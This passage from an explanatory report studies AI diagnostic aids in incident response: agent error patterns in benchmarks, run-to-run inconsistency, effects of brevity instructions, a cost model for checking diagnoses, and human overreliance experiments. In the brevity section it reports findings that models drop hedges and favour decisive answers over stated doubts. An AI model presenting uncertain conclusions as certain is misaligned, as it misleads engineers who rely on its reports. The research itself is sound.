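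Accuracy alone also doesn't show whether an agent collected the evidence it needed. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) compared the evidence that agents collected with the evidence each diagnosis required. In about a fifth of cases, the model Qwen3-14B collected all the required evidence and still gave the wrong diagnosis. In up to 9% of cases, it gave the right diagnosis without having collected all the required evidence. A team replaying its incidents should therefore score the cause, the account of how the fault spread and the cited evidence separately.

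### How agents arrive at wrong diagnoses

Riddell and colleagues sorted reasoning errors into 16 types and used GPT-5 to label them in 3,073 records of investigations by AI models. A correct answer was at least 45% less likely when any one of four types was present: settling on one hypothesis too early, repeating steps without progress, choosing evidence arbitrarily, or keeping a belief that later evidence contradicted. This is only an association, and the labels depend partly on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect how they reached their answers.

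Weaker and stronger models may fail in different ways. Lu and colleagues examined 154 failed investigations by hand. The agent had not compared the incident with an earlier healthy period in 52% of Qwen's failures and 26% of Sonnet's. Sonnet more often gathered the evidence but misread it. In 86% of its failures, it misjudged which side of a call between two services the data described, compared with 62% of Qwen's. A list of skipped checks would probably expose more of Qwen's mistakes than Sonnet's, because an agent that has misread the data will still report the check as done.

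Agents can also treat a search that returns nothing as evidence that nothing is wrong. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1 1,247 security alerts, 225 of them related to real attacks, and tested five common ways of organising its work. Each missed at least 40% of the attack alerts. With ReAct, the model dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, but 30.3% when at least one search returned records. Triaging security alerts differs from diagnosing faults, and nearly all of these attack alerts came from two kinds of scanning. Still, Lu and colleagues found that agents had taken silence or missing data as a sign of health in 30% of Sonnet's failed diagnoses and 44% of Qwen's. In the certificate case, an agent might search the payment service's log for certificate errors, find none because another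 component records them, and rule the certificate out.

In the alert study, asking the model to review its own work introduced more errors than it fixed. One form of self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions and spoiled 79 right ones, and another corrected 25 and spoiled 132. A redesign did help. Separate agents proposed, challenged and judged each decision, and dismissing an alert required stronger evidence than passing it on. With the same model, the share of missed attack alerts fell to 3.1%. An aid's error rate can therefore change a great deal when its maker reorganises it, even with the same underlying model, so the team should repeat its replay after every such change.

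### A configuration error that looked like broken hardware

*TSGuard* (Yang, Deng et al., 2026) describes a case from Microsoft's Azure cloud. A customer was running an AI workload on a rented machine with eight InfiniBand network cards, which carry the workload's data at high speed, and one ordinary Ethernet card for control traffic. The job failed with a warning that NCCL, the software that moves data between graphics processors, could not open a device called mlx5_1.

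GPT-4o, which much stronger models have since replaced, gave a hardware failure as the most likely cause and suggested confirming it with ibv_devinfo, a standard tool for inspecting InfiniBand cards. The on-call engineers found that the customer had mistakenly included mlx5_1, an Ethernet card, in NCCL_IB_HCA, the environment variable that tells NCCL which cards to use. The card worked, but NCCL was trying to use it for InfiniBand.

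The suggested check could not have revealed the mistake. For security reasons, ibv_devinfo is unavailable inside containers (the isolated environments where such jobs run) on these machines, even when everything is working. A customer who tried it could easily have taken its failure as proof of broken hardware.

Imagine that the customer had received only this invented verdict:

> Root cause: network card failure. Move the job to another machine.

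Another machine of the same type would have produced the same error, because the faulty setting would have moved with the job. The diagnosis omits the device name, the model's reliance on an error message, and the fact that nobody had checked the configuration. The device name is the most useful of these to an expert. Azure's on-call engineers knew that mlx5_1 was the control card, so a report that mentioned it could have alerted them within seconds. The name would have meant much less to the customer.

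A longer report might have made matters worse for the customer, because the check the model suggested was misleading. The diagnosis was also plausible to anyone used to these systems, who would expect hardware trouble, since faults related to graphics processors alone accounted for 52% of the about 1,300 incidents that Yang and colleagues analysed. In another of their cases, a graphics-processor error disappeared after a reboot and came back when training resumed. The cause was a mismatch between two versions of the driver software, but for a while the reboot would have seemed to confirm a hardware fault.

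### Average accuracy and consistency

An aid that is right 60% of the time could be right on every attempt for 60% of incidents and wrong on every attempt for the rest, or it could be right on three attempts out of five for every incident. Running the aid again helps only in the second case, where the engineer could tell from conflicting answers that something is wrong.

Real agents show a mixture of the two. Jha and colleagues ran agents repeatedly on simulated incidents. The agent using Gemini 3 Flash, the best model they tested, found the cause in at least one run for 89% of incidents, in most runs for 74%, and in every run for only 51%. So for 38% of incidents, whether an engineer received a correct diagnosis would depend on which run she saw. A programmer can test several versions of a program and keep one that passes, but Jha and colleagues point out that testing a diagnosis during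 an outage means acting on it, which carries its own risk.

Other errors recur in every run. In a further test by Lu and colleagues, an agent using the model Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro was right in 43.5% of runs on average and found the cause at least once in five runs for 62.3% of incidents. If every incident had had the same 43.5% chance of success in every run, the agent would have found the cause at least once for about 94% of them. The agent was therefore consistently wrong about many incidents, so getting the same answer five times would not have proved that answer right.

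An AI model's diagnoses can vary between runs even when randomness is removed from the model. *TriFleetRCA* used settings that always pick the most likely next word, but the results still varied because the available log lines depended on exactly when the analysis ran. In the related field of business data analysis, *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents* (2026) found that an agent changed its data sources or its interpretation between runs on 41 of 50 questions. A team should replay each incident several times and record both the aid's average accuracy and the share of incidents it diagnoses correctly every time.

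### Whether asking for a short answer makes the diagnosis worse

A team that wants short reports may tell the model to be brief, but that instruction could affect the investigation as well as the write-up.

Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025), in *Phare*, asked 17 models factual questions with either a neutral instruction or one such as "Answer the question briefly". The instruction to be brief made 11 models significantly worse at resisting misinformation, with drops of up to 20%. Some questions rested on false or satirical stories, and a model needs space to explain that the premise is wrong. An engineer in the certificate case could create the same problem by asking why the 14:02 deployment broke payments. The tested models are now old. Giskard (2025), the company behind the test, later reported that newer models resisted hallucination no better than models from 18 months earlier,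 but that comparison did not isolate the effect of brevity.

In a more recent case, from April 2026, Anthropic instructed its programming agent, Claude Code, to write at most 25 words between tool uses and at most 100 in final responses. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, the final limit had an exception for tasks that needed more detail. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but broader tests later found a 3% drop in quality for two models (InfoQ, 2026), and the company withdrew the instruction after four days. Anthropic attributes the harm to the instruction in combination with other prompt changes, so the word limits may not be the only cause.

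A drop of that size is easy to miss because detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 77% takes about 2,900 diagnoses per version, according to the sample-size formula used earlier for overreliance. Fewer may be enough if both versions diagnose the same incidents.

*Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) describes training that made a model's responses 30% to 60% shorter without a significant loss of accuracy. Most of the reduction came from wrong answers, which tended to be much longer than right ones. Lu and colleagues likewise found that failed investigations took more steps than successful ones. Length limits are probably harmful when they cut short work the model still needs to do. It is safer to let the agent investigate for as long as it needs and then write the short report.

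Caveats can still disappear when a diagnosis is shortened. A note such as "probably the deployment; certificate not checked" can easily become "Root cause: the deployment". *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites earlier findings that models favour decisive answers over hedged ones and explain probabilities less often when a scenario is more severe. A model may therefore be especially likely to leave out its doubts during an outage. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes dropped hedges in a checklist for judging summaries, but doesn't report how often they occur. There seems to be no published rate for shortened fault diagnoses.

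A team can measure both effects on its own incidents. To test whether brevity harms the investigation, it can run the aid with and without the instruction to be brief and compare how often each version identifies the right cause. To see what the write-up leaves out, it can take finished investigations, mark every caveat that could change the engineer's decision, and count how many appear in the short report.

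## Deciding how much checking the deadline allows

At 14:12, with payments failing, the on-call engineer has a message attributing the failures to the 14:02 deployment. Her team has replayed past incidents, so she knows roughly how often such a diagnosis is wrong. She can roll back now or first spend a few minutes checking whether the deployment is the cause. Checking delays the repair if the diagnosis is right but avoids a useless rollback if it is wrong.

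### When a check is worth its time

Let p be the probability that the diagnosis is wrong, C the minutes she loses by acting on a wrong diagnosis, and t the minutes a check takes. Let d be the detection rate, the share of wrong diagnoses that the check exposes. If she acts at once, she loses pC minutes on average. If she checks first, she always loses t, and she also loses C whenever the diagnosis is wrong and the check misses it, which happens with probability p(1 − d). Checking is better when

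t + p(1 − d)C < pC, or more simply, p × d × C > t.

Suppose the new version has changed the database. A needless rollback then takes ten minutes to carry out and ten to reverse. Repairing the payment records that the old version wrote in the wrong format takes another five, so C is 25 minutes. C excludes the time she needs to find the real cause, because she has to spend that time however she learns of the mistake.

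If the aid is wrong in 20% of such cases and a three-minute check catches 90% of its mistakes, acting at once loses her an average of 0.2 × 25 = 5 minutes. Checking first reduces that to 3 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 25 = 3.5 minutes, so she should check. Any check with the same detection rate is worth making if it takes less than 4.5 minutes.

The break-even error rate, above which checking pays, is t / (d × C). For the three-minute check it is about 13%, and for a check that takes 30 seconds it is about 2%. With a detection rate of 90%, it varies as follows:

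| Cost of acting on a wrong diagnosis | 30-second check | 3-minute check | 10-minute check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 6% | 33% | Never worth it |
| 25 minutes | 2% | 13% | 44% |
| 2 hours | 0.5% | 3% | 9% |

The top row applies when a mistaken rollback wastes ten minutes but does no other harm. If the aid is wrong 20% of the time, the engineer should skip the three-minute check and roll back. The bottom row applies when the action is hard to undo, such as switching to a backup database that lacks the latest orders.

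A more expensive outage does not by itself justify skipping the check. If each minute of failed payments costs €1,000 instead of €100, three minutes of checking cost ten times as much, but so do the 25 minutes lost to a wrong rollback.

But a fixed deadline can change whether she should check first. Suppose a queue of unpaid orders will overflow in 14 minutes, and the only other possible cause is an expired certificate, which takes five minutes to renew. If she rolls back at once, she prevents the overflow 80% of the time. If she checks first, she has 11 minutes left, which is enough for either repair, and she succeeds 98% of the time. But if the queue will overflow in 12 minutes, checking leaves her only nine minutes, which is too short for a rollback. She would then succeed only when the check revealed an expired certificate, which would happen 18% of the time, so she should roll back immediately.

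Sometimes she can check the diagnosis while the rollback runs. If she finds after three minutes that the diagnosis is wrong and stops the rollback, she might need another three minutes to undo its changes. Her average loss is then 0.2 × (0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 25), or about 1.6 minutes. This only works if the rollback needs little attention and doesn't destroy the evidence. Restarting a server clears its memory, for example, so she may have to save a copy of the memory first.

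The rule also assumes that a check never makes her reject a right diagnosis. Suppose each such mistake leads to 15 minutes of searching elsewhere. If checking makes her reject 5% of right diagnoses, it adds 0.8 × 0.05 × 15 = 0.6 minutes to the average. That brings the average to 4.1 minutes, which is still less than the 5 minutes for acting at once. If she rejects more than one in eight right diagnoses, acting at once is faster on average.

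The detection rate is the easiest of these quantities to misjudge. Confirming that a deployment happened at 14:02 takes seconds, but the deployment happened in both the deployment case and the certificate case, so this check has a detection rate of zero and is never worth making. The hardware test that GPT-4o suggested in the Azure incident had the same defect, because it also failed on healthy machines. An engineer can distinguish the deployment case from the certificate case by checking whether servers on the old version are also failing, and this check would be much quicker if the report included that information.

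### When relying more is sensible

If the aid is wrong only 5% of the time, the three-minute check takes more time than it saves, so the engineer should act on every diagnosis at once. Her overreliance would be 100%, but she would lose an average of 1.25 minutes per incident instead of the 3.1 she would lose by checking.

Relying more on an aid under time pressure is not always overreliance. Many of the extra diagnoses people accept may be right, and accepting a few more wrong ones can be worth the time saved. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice and Keller (2009) had people search for targets in a simulated drone task with the help of an aid. Time pressure made participants depend on the aid more, which improved their performance if it was highly reliable and harmed it if it was not. A follow-up, *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, found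 that people with plenty of time tended to ignore the reliable aid and did worse than it would have done alone, while hurried people tended to comply and did at least as well as the aid.

### What time pressure does to people

The rule describes what an engineer should do, but people in a hurry may skip checks that are worth making. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, tested this with logic puzzles. Online participants used a list of rules to choose a medicine for a sick alien based on its symptoms. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a workable but worse one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. The researchers counted accepting a worse or wrong medicine as overreliance. To create time pressure, they showed one timer for the session and another that allowed 60 seconds per puzzle,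 though participants could go over that limit.

In the larger of two experiments, 316 participants worked for 20 minutes, with or without timers. Among those who saw the advice together with the puzzle, overreliance was 41% without timers and 59% with them. Among those who had to answer before seeing the advice, it was 36% without timers and 44% with them.

The other experiment, with 159 participants, alternated five-minute blocks with and without timers. For people who saw the advice first, overreliance was 51% without timers and 56% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. People who had worked with a timer kept working fast in later blocks without one, which may have hidden some of the effect. Engineers who train only in rushed drills might likewise keep rushing when they have time to check.

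Hurrying reduced accuracy surprisingly little among participants who saw the AI's advice first. In the larger experiment, their average time per puzzle fell from 76 seconds to 41, while their accuracy fell only from 77% to 74%. Among people without any AI, accuracy fell from 66% to 51%. On those averages, a hurried participant with the advice would score about 22 points in 20 minutes, and an unhurried one about 12. Since the only penalty for a wrong answer was the missed point, relying on the AI to save time was a good strategy. The experiment therefore shows that people check less when hurried, but not that they would do so if each mistake lost them 25 minutes.

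Experts have more reason to trust their own judgment. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 28 pathology staff estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. They had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the threshold for a type of genetic test.

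Wrong advice overturned a correct judgment in 19 of 280 estimates (about 7%) with the countdown and in 19 of 280 without it. But the average error in those cases was 28 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19 without it. Across all the images, staff also moved closer to the AI's figure under time pressure.

With so few cases, the equal rates are weak evidence that time pressure makes no difference, because a true change of about four percentage points in either direction would also fit the data. Some staff might have crossed the threshold on a second attempt without any advice. The 7% is a share of all estimates, including those with accurate advice, so it can't be compared with the overreliance rates from the puzzles.

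*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) analysed the same experiment further, treating each final estimate as a weighted mix of the person's earlier estimate and the AI's figure. The AI's figure had almost as much weight as the person's own, and more under time pressure than without it. Psychologists call this pull towards a given figure anchoring. More experienced staff, and those who had been more confident when working alone, relied less on the AI. An engineer deciding whether to roll back can't settle on a point between their own view and the AI's, so the larger errors have no exact counterpart in an outage.

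People may not notice that they are relying more on the AI. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a companion analysis, found that average confidence was 3.65 out of 5 without the countdown and 3.63 with it. Asking engineers whether they felt rushed into a decision would probably not reveal the increased reliance.

In other experiments, people have looked at less evidence when hurried. In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey used a simulated search of medical images. Participants searched less of each image under time pressure, and also when they had an automated aid, which they tended to follow without checking thoroughly. A highly reliable aid cancelled the harm from time pressure, but people who used it still did worse than the aid alone.

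In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) tested advice that gave only a verdict. Their 129 participants judged whether two photographs showed the same person, then saw a simulated recognition system's answer and could change their own. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time. The photographs disappeared after two, five or ten seconds, so participants could not check the system's answer against them.

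Participants changed their answers in 17.7% of trials when they had two seconds to look, and in 14.8% when they had ten. This was partly because their first answers were worse after two seconds, so they disagreed with the system more often. The advice also improved their accuracy most when they had two seconds. Time pressure did not significantly increase the number of system errors they accepted, but the system made only two errors at each time limit, so the experiment could easily have missed an increase.

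### Combining time pressure with different explanations

Testing whether a verdict-only report is more dangerous under pressure requires varying both the deadline and the report. Haduong and Smith (2024) came close to doing this in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*. They asked 302 online workers whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants answered alone, saw an AI's verdict, which was wrong half the time, and answered again. Some saw only the verdict, some saw it with highlights on words that had influenced it, and others saw it with an explanation ChatGPT had written to fit it.

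Every participant judged reviews under three payment schemes. In the first, a right answer earned 50 cents. In the second, a wrong answer also cost them 80 cents. In the third, they had to answer correctly within 30 seconds to earn the 50 cents.

The threat of losing money made people spend 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy barely changed. The time limit made participants faster, and they finished in about 20 seconds on average, with a third of the allowed time left.

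Under time pressure, participants who saw either kind of explanation became worse at telling when to follow the AI. They adopted correct advice less often and gave up correct answers for wrong advice more often. Those who saw only the verdict also gave up more correct answers, but they adopted correct advice about as often as without a time limit. The written explanation helped on both measures when there was no time limit, but the limit cancelled that benefit. These patterns are tentative because time pressure significantly predicted overall accuracy but neither reliance measure.

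In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave people 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject an automated aid's choice of uncrewed vehicle for a mission. They also varied how much of the aid's reasoning people saw. Showing more of it made decisions more accurate, and *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found that it also made correct decisions faster in a similar task. But people were still less accurate with 12 seconds than with 25, and showing more reasoning did not reduce that difference.

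No published experiment seems to have given people short and long versions of the same diagnosis under different deadlines. In Swaroop and colleagues' experiments, the advice always came with an explanation, which named an intermediate symptom that participants could easily verify. The researchers leave open whether a recommendation alone would have the same effect, so their rise from 41% to 59% is not an estimate for reports that give only a verdict. Without an explanation, hurried engineers would have less to check, but they would also find the diagnosis less persuasive.

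The test of report formats described earlier could settle the question if the experimenter also varied the deadline. However, detecting whether a deadline changes a format's effect by 15 percentage points takes about four times as many participants as detecting a 15-point effect of the format itself, so the earlier example would need more than 500 engineers instead of 136.

### Why the results conflict

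Rosbach and colleagues cite research on luggage screening as evidence that time pressure can reduce reliance on an aid rather than increase it. People had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect an X-ray. When they saw the aid's advice before inspecting it, the shorter limit harmed their performance, as it did for people without an aid. When the advice came afterwards, the shorter limit harmed only people without an aid. Worse performance does not by itself show reduced reliance, because hurried people can perform badly by following an aid too little or by following it in the wrong cases.

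The main experiments also differed in what they asked of people:

| Experiment | Time limit | When people saw the advice | Effect of time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaroop and colleagues, larger experiment | 60 seconds suggested | With the puzzle | Overreliance rose from 41% to 59% |
| Swaroop and colleagues, larger experiment | 60 seconds suggested, then 20 to reconsider | After their own answer | Overreliance rose from 36% to 44% |
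| Rosbach and colleagues | 10 seconds | With the image, weeks after their own estimate | Correct judgments overturned equally often, but larger errors |
| Hua and colleagues | 2 to 10 seconds of viewing | After their own answer | Answers changed more often |
| Haduong and Smith | 30 seconds to earn a bonus | After their own answer | More right answers abandoned |

Whether people see the advice before or after forming their own answer probably explains some of the conflict. Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which people always answered before they saw the advice. Giving people less time for their first answer did not consistently make them rely more on the AI, and giving them less time to reconsider usually made them rely on it less. A plausible reason is that hurried people keep whatever answer they already have. If so, a hurried engineer who reads the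 aid's message first after an alarm would tend to keep the aid's answer. Asking for her own judgment first might help, though it takes time.

How well people can do the task alone also matters. Hua and colleagues first ran their experiment with an easier set of faces and found no significant effect, perhaps because participants did so well unaided that they hardly needed the system. People judging hotel reviews without help get about 55% right, barely better than guessing, so even an unhurried participant has little chance of catching a wrong verdict. The logic puzzles lie between these extremes, because people can solve them if they take their time but often can't when hurried. An outage is probably most like the puzzles, because an engineer with enough time will usually find the cause.

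"Time pressure" covers very different situations. A two-second viewing limit restricts what a person can see, whereas a timer that people can overrun mostly affects how rushed they feel. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists in practice work through a pile of specimens without a countdown for each one. An on-call engineer may have no fixed limit but face mounting losses and colleagues asking for news. None of these experiments reproduced those conditions, so they are better evidence that hurried people check less than they are of how many wrong diagnoses engineers would accept.

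### Checking at night

Outages also happen at night, when people may be tired. In an experiment on sleep loss, people checked an automated aid's diagnoses more when they were tired. Thirty-two engineering students ran a simulated life-support system and used the aid to diagnose its faults. They worked one session by day and another at night, after more than 20 hours awake. The experimenters warned them that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect and told them to check its diagnoses.

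The aid was right about every fault until late in the second session, when it gave one wrong diagnosis. Seven of the 16 students who received it by day acted on it, compared with one of the 16 who received it at night. At night, students opened 97% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92% by day, and took about three seconds longer before ordering a repair. But at night they also reported more effort and responded more slowly to a secondary task.

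Among the students who received the wrong diagnosis by day, those who caught it had opened every reading needed to test it, while those who acted on it had opened about 62% of those readings on average. A complete check would have taken seconds and, in this case, would probably have prevented the error.

This is one of the few experiments in which people with engineering training diagnosed technical faults. But each student saw only one wrong diagnosis, and sleep loss is not the same as time pressure. The students had also been awake all day with few competing demands, while an on-call engineer may wake to an alarm and have to start work within minutes. The result is a reason not to assume that tired engineers will accept more wrong diagnoses, but it doesn't show that relying on tired engineers at night is safe.

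### Working out the answer before the outage

An engineer can't estimate four quantities while payments are failing. Her team can do it in advance for each common action, using the aid's error rate on past incidents and the times from practice runs. The incident instructions might then contain two lines like these:

Before rolling back after a database change, engineers should take three minutes to compare the old and new servers. If the action is only restarting a single spare server, they should do it immediately.

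The instructions should also cover when she should skip the check to meet a hard deadline. In the example of the overflowing queue, the rollback takes ten minutes, so she has time for the three-minute check only if at least 13 minutes remain.

A written time allowance could also reduce unnecessary haste. Haduong and Smith's participants decided with about ten seconds to spare. An engineer who knows that three minutes of checking are worthwhile may be less likely to skip them. Nobody seems to have tested whether such an allowance works during real outages.

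The team has to revise these instructions when the aid changes. If its error rate on rollbacks falls from 20% to 10%, it drops below the 13% break-even rate, and engineers should stop making the three-minute check. Without the check, they would no longer notice errors before acting, so the team would depend on incident reviews to find out if the aid became less accurate again.

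## Choosing between a system state, a diagnosis and an instruction

How much the engineer has to check depends on what kind of statement the aid has made. "Root cause: the 14:02 deployment. Roll it back" contains a diagnosis, which names the cause, and an instruction, which tells her what to do. It leaves out the state of the system, meaning what the service is doing now. An aid could send any of these alone or in combination. In the certificate case, it might send one of these messages:

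| Output | Message | What the engineer still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| State | Since 14:10, card payments have failed on servers with the old version and with the new one. | The cause and the remedy |
| Diagnosis | The 14:02 deployment is the cause. | Whether that is true, and the remedy |
| Instruction | Roll back the 14:02 deployment. | Which fault the rollback is meant to repair, and whether it will |

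The first message is true, and it is strong evidence that the deployment didn't cause the failures, because the old servers are failing too. But the engineer has to draw that conclusion herself, and a true description of the system state can also mislead her. "Card payments are failing on the new servers" would be just as accurate, but it would suggest that the deployment was the cause.

An instruction can be wrong even when the diagnosis behind it is right. Rolling back after a database change, for example, could make the outage worse. An engineer who receives only the instruction also has to guess the diagnosis before she can check it.

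Researchers who study automation divide this work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. A report of the system's state mostly covers the first stage, a diagnosis the second and an instruction the third. An aid that performed the rollback would cover the fourth. They usually expect an aid that covers later stages to save more work when it is right and do more harm when it is wrong, because a person who works out less herself has fewer chances to notice a contradiction.

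### Experiments in which instructions did more harm

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes two earlier experiments that fit this expectation. In the first, by Sarter and Schroeder, 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches during which ice formed on the wings or on the tailplane, the small horizontal surface at the back of the aircraft. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that also recommended a response.

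Both displays helped when they were accurate, but pilots with an inaccurate display did worse than pilots with no aid, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted the display. The harm was greatest with the command display and in types of icing the pilots did not know well.

Despite its name, the status display worked more like a diagnosis than a report of the system's state, because it showed pilots which part of the aircraft had iced over. The experiment is therefore evidence that a wrong instruction does more harm than a wrong diagnosis, but also that a wrong diagnosis does harm even without an instruction. Each group had nine pilots, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

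Rovira and colleagues compared four aids for military-style command decisions. One only organised information, and the other three supported the decision itself to different degrees. All four improved decisions when the aid was accurate. Wrong advice made decisions less accurate than they were without an aid, and the loss was greatest when the aid recommended one option as the best.

### Three aids that gave the same wrong diagnosis

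Manzey and colleagues' own first experiment was closer to an engineer's work. Fifty-six engineering students supervised a space capsule's simulated life-support system, much like the one in the sleep-loss experiment. Valves could block, leak or stick open, and sensors could fail. When an alarm went off, the student had to identify the fault and order the matching repair, then control the affected part of the system by hand for the 60 seconds the repair took. Meanwhile, they had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon whenever it appeared.

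Fourteen students worked without an aid throughout. The others were in three groups of 14, each with a different aid. One aid only named the fault. Another also listed the actions to take, and the third carried out those actions as soon as the student confirmed the diagnosis.

Students could check a diagnosis by clicking on gauges and graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. Checking most diagnoses took two to four readings. The experimenters had trained the students for several hours on the first day, told them that the aid was highly reliable but imperfect, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. In the experiment itself, the aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong.

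| Aid | Students who accepted the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 6 of 14 (42.9%) |
| Diagnosis and recommended actions | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| Diagnosis and actions, carried out on confirmation | 5 of 14 (35.7%) |

Thirteen of the 14 unaided students identified the same fault correctly, so it was well within the students' ability.

Until then, students with an aid had ordered the right repair at the first attempt for nearly every fault, compared with 91% for students without one. On these figures, an aid would increase the overall share of correct first repairs as long as it was wrong less than about one time in five. That threshold is rough, because students would presumably have checked more carefully if the aid had failed that often.

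The differences between the three aids were not statistically significant, but the groups were too small to show that instructions are harmless. Adding the list of actions to the diagnosis could plausibly have lowered the share of students who accepted the error by up to 30 percentage points or raised it by up to 44. No student received an instruction without a diagnosis, and no student received only a report of the system's state.

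The third aid did change how students checked. Students with this aid ordered a repair about 21 seconds after the alarm, compared with about 28 seconds for students with either of the other aids, although all three displayed the same diagnosis. For the hardest faults, two possible causes produced similar readings, and students could tell them apart only by intervening in the system and watching what happened. Students with the third aid were more likely to skip that step.

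An on-call engineer would be in a similar position if the aid's message came with a "Roll back" button. A good test of the diagnosis would be to roll back one server and see whether it recovers, but the button would make it easier to roll back all the servers at once.

### Evidence that people open but do not take in

Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed, and those readings clearly contradicted the aid. The other 7 had left some of the necessary readings unopened.

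The time students spent on each reading suggests why some missed the aid's error. While the aid was right, these students spent about as long on each reading as those who would later catch the error. When it was wrong, the students who caught the error slowed down, presumably because something did not fit, while those who missed it kept their usual pace.

Manzey and colleagues concluded that many of these students had looked at the readings without taking them in. Students who had noticed the contradiction and discounted it would probably have hesitated, at least briefly.

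To separate the two explanations, the researchers ran a second experiment with 88 engineering students, who all had the aid that carried out actions once the student confirmed them. At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. As soon as a student accepted or rejected it, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the aid had proposed, which readings the student had opened and how those readings compared.

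Eleven students accepted the error. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. Of the five who had, four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of those four said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, but it had been much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he could give no clear reason for following it. Of the 77 students who caught the error, just four could not recall all the necessary readings.

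Five students is a small sample, and their answers don't completely rule out discounting. A student could have noticed the low flow, assumed that the aid was right and then remembered the flow as normal. But the pattern is consistent with the timings in the first experiment, and inattention explains both more simply.

Across the two experiments, 29 students accepted a wrong diagnosis. Of these, 16 had opened all the evidence and 13 had not, so putting evidence in the report would have given something new to fewer than half of them. In the certificate case, an engineer might open a graph of failed payments, see two lines climb at 14:10 and take this as confirmation that the deployment broke the service, even though one of the lines is for the old servers. A link to the graph would help her open it sooner, but she could still overlook what it means.

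The aid could state the contradiction in words, but if it had recognised the contradiction, it would probably not have named the deployment as the cause. It could more easily state what its own diagnosis predicts:

> If the deployment is the cause, servers on the old version should be working. Failed payments on old servers since 14:10: 94%.

An aid can state the reading its diagnosis predicts without detecting that the diagnosis is wrong. Showing the actual reading beside it makes the conflict hard to miss. Manzey and colleagues did not test such a display in their study of students.

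The level of overreliance in these experiments is a poor guide to what engineers would do in an outage, because it varied widely even among students doing essentially the same task in a laboratory. The aid that carried out actions misled 36% of students in the first experiment. In the second, it misled 20% of those who had never seen it fail and 5% of those who had. Manzey and colleagues also cite two earlier studies with essentially the same task, in which 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis.

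### A suggested route compared with a map

Friesen, Borst and colleagues (2022), in *Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight*, compared an instruction with two ways of showing the situation. Eight helicopter pilots flew a simulator between targets while avoiding areas of bad weather. They had to choose the shortest safe route and judge whether their fuel would last. Each pilot flew two courses with each of three displays:

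- A plain map showed the helicopter, the targets and the bad weather.
- An advisory display added a suggested route, which the software had calculated as the shortest safe one.
- A constraint display added the area in which the pilot could safely make a turn, with rings showing how much distance each turning point would add.

The software evaluated only routes with a single turn, and it did not account for bad weather that appeared during the flight, although the map showed this weather. Each course contained a situation that exposed one of these limitations.

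| Situation | Plain map | Suggested route | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gap between two areas of bad weather allowed a shorter route with two turns | 8 of 8 chose the best route | 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| New bad weather blocked the suggested route | 6 of 8 chose the best direction | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

Pilots made the best choice in 6 of these 16 situations with the suggested route, and in 14 of 16 with each of the other displays. The difference was statistically reliable for the gap but not for the new weather.

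In the second situation, the pilots could see that the suggestion was wrong, because the route on the screen ran straight through the new weather. Half of them still flew around the weather on the side that the suggestion had favoured, although this was now the longer way. Friesen and colleagues think that the visible route primed the pilots to take the nearest workable alternative. Similarly, an engineer who cannot roll back the deployment might try to repair the new version when she should be asking whether the deployment caused the failure.

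The suggested route also seems to have affected judgments about fuel. The researchers excluded one pilot's fuel predictions because of trouble with the controls. When the new weather appeared, three of the remaining seven overestimated their range with the suggested route, one with the constraint display and none with the plain map. The three who did so with the suggested route had all chosen the longer way round. These numbers are too small to be reliable, and the suggested route had helped on the course without new weather, where no pilot who had it wrongly expected the fuel to last to the end.

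Pilots preferred the suggested route to both other displays and rated it highly even for situations where it was wrong. They found the constraint display useful in principle but hard to learn, and some complained about the work it required. A team that chooses a report format by asking its engineers which they prefer could therefore pick the one that leads to the worst decisions.

The plain map did as well as the constraint display in the unusual situations. This doesn't show that an aid for engineers should report only the state of the system, because fault diagnosis is harder to do from a display than route planning. The map showed the pilots everything they needed, whereas an engineer who receives only the state still has to trace the symptoms back to their cause.

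### A wrong diagnosis compared with no diagnosis

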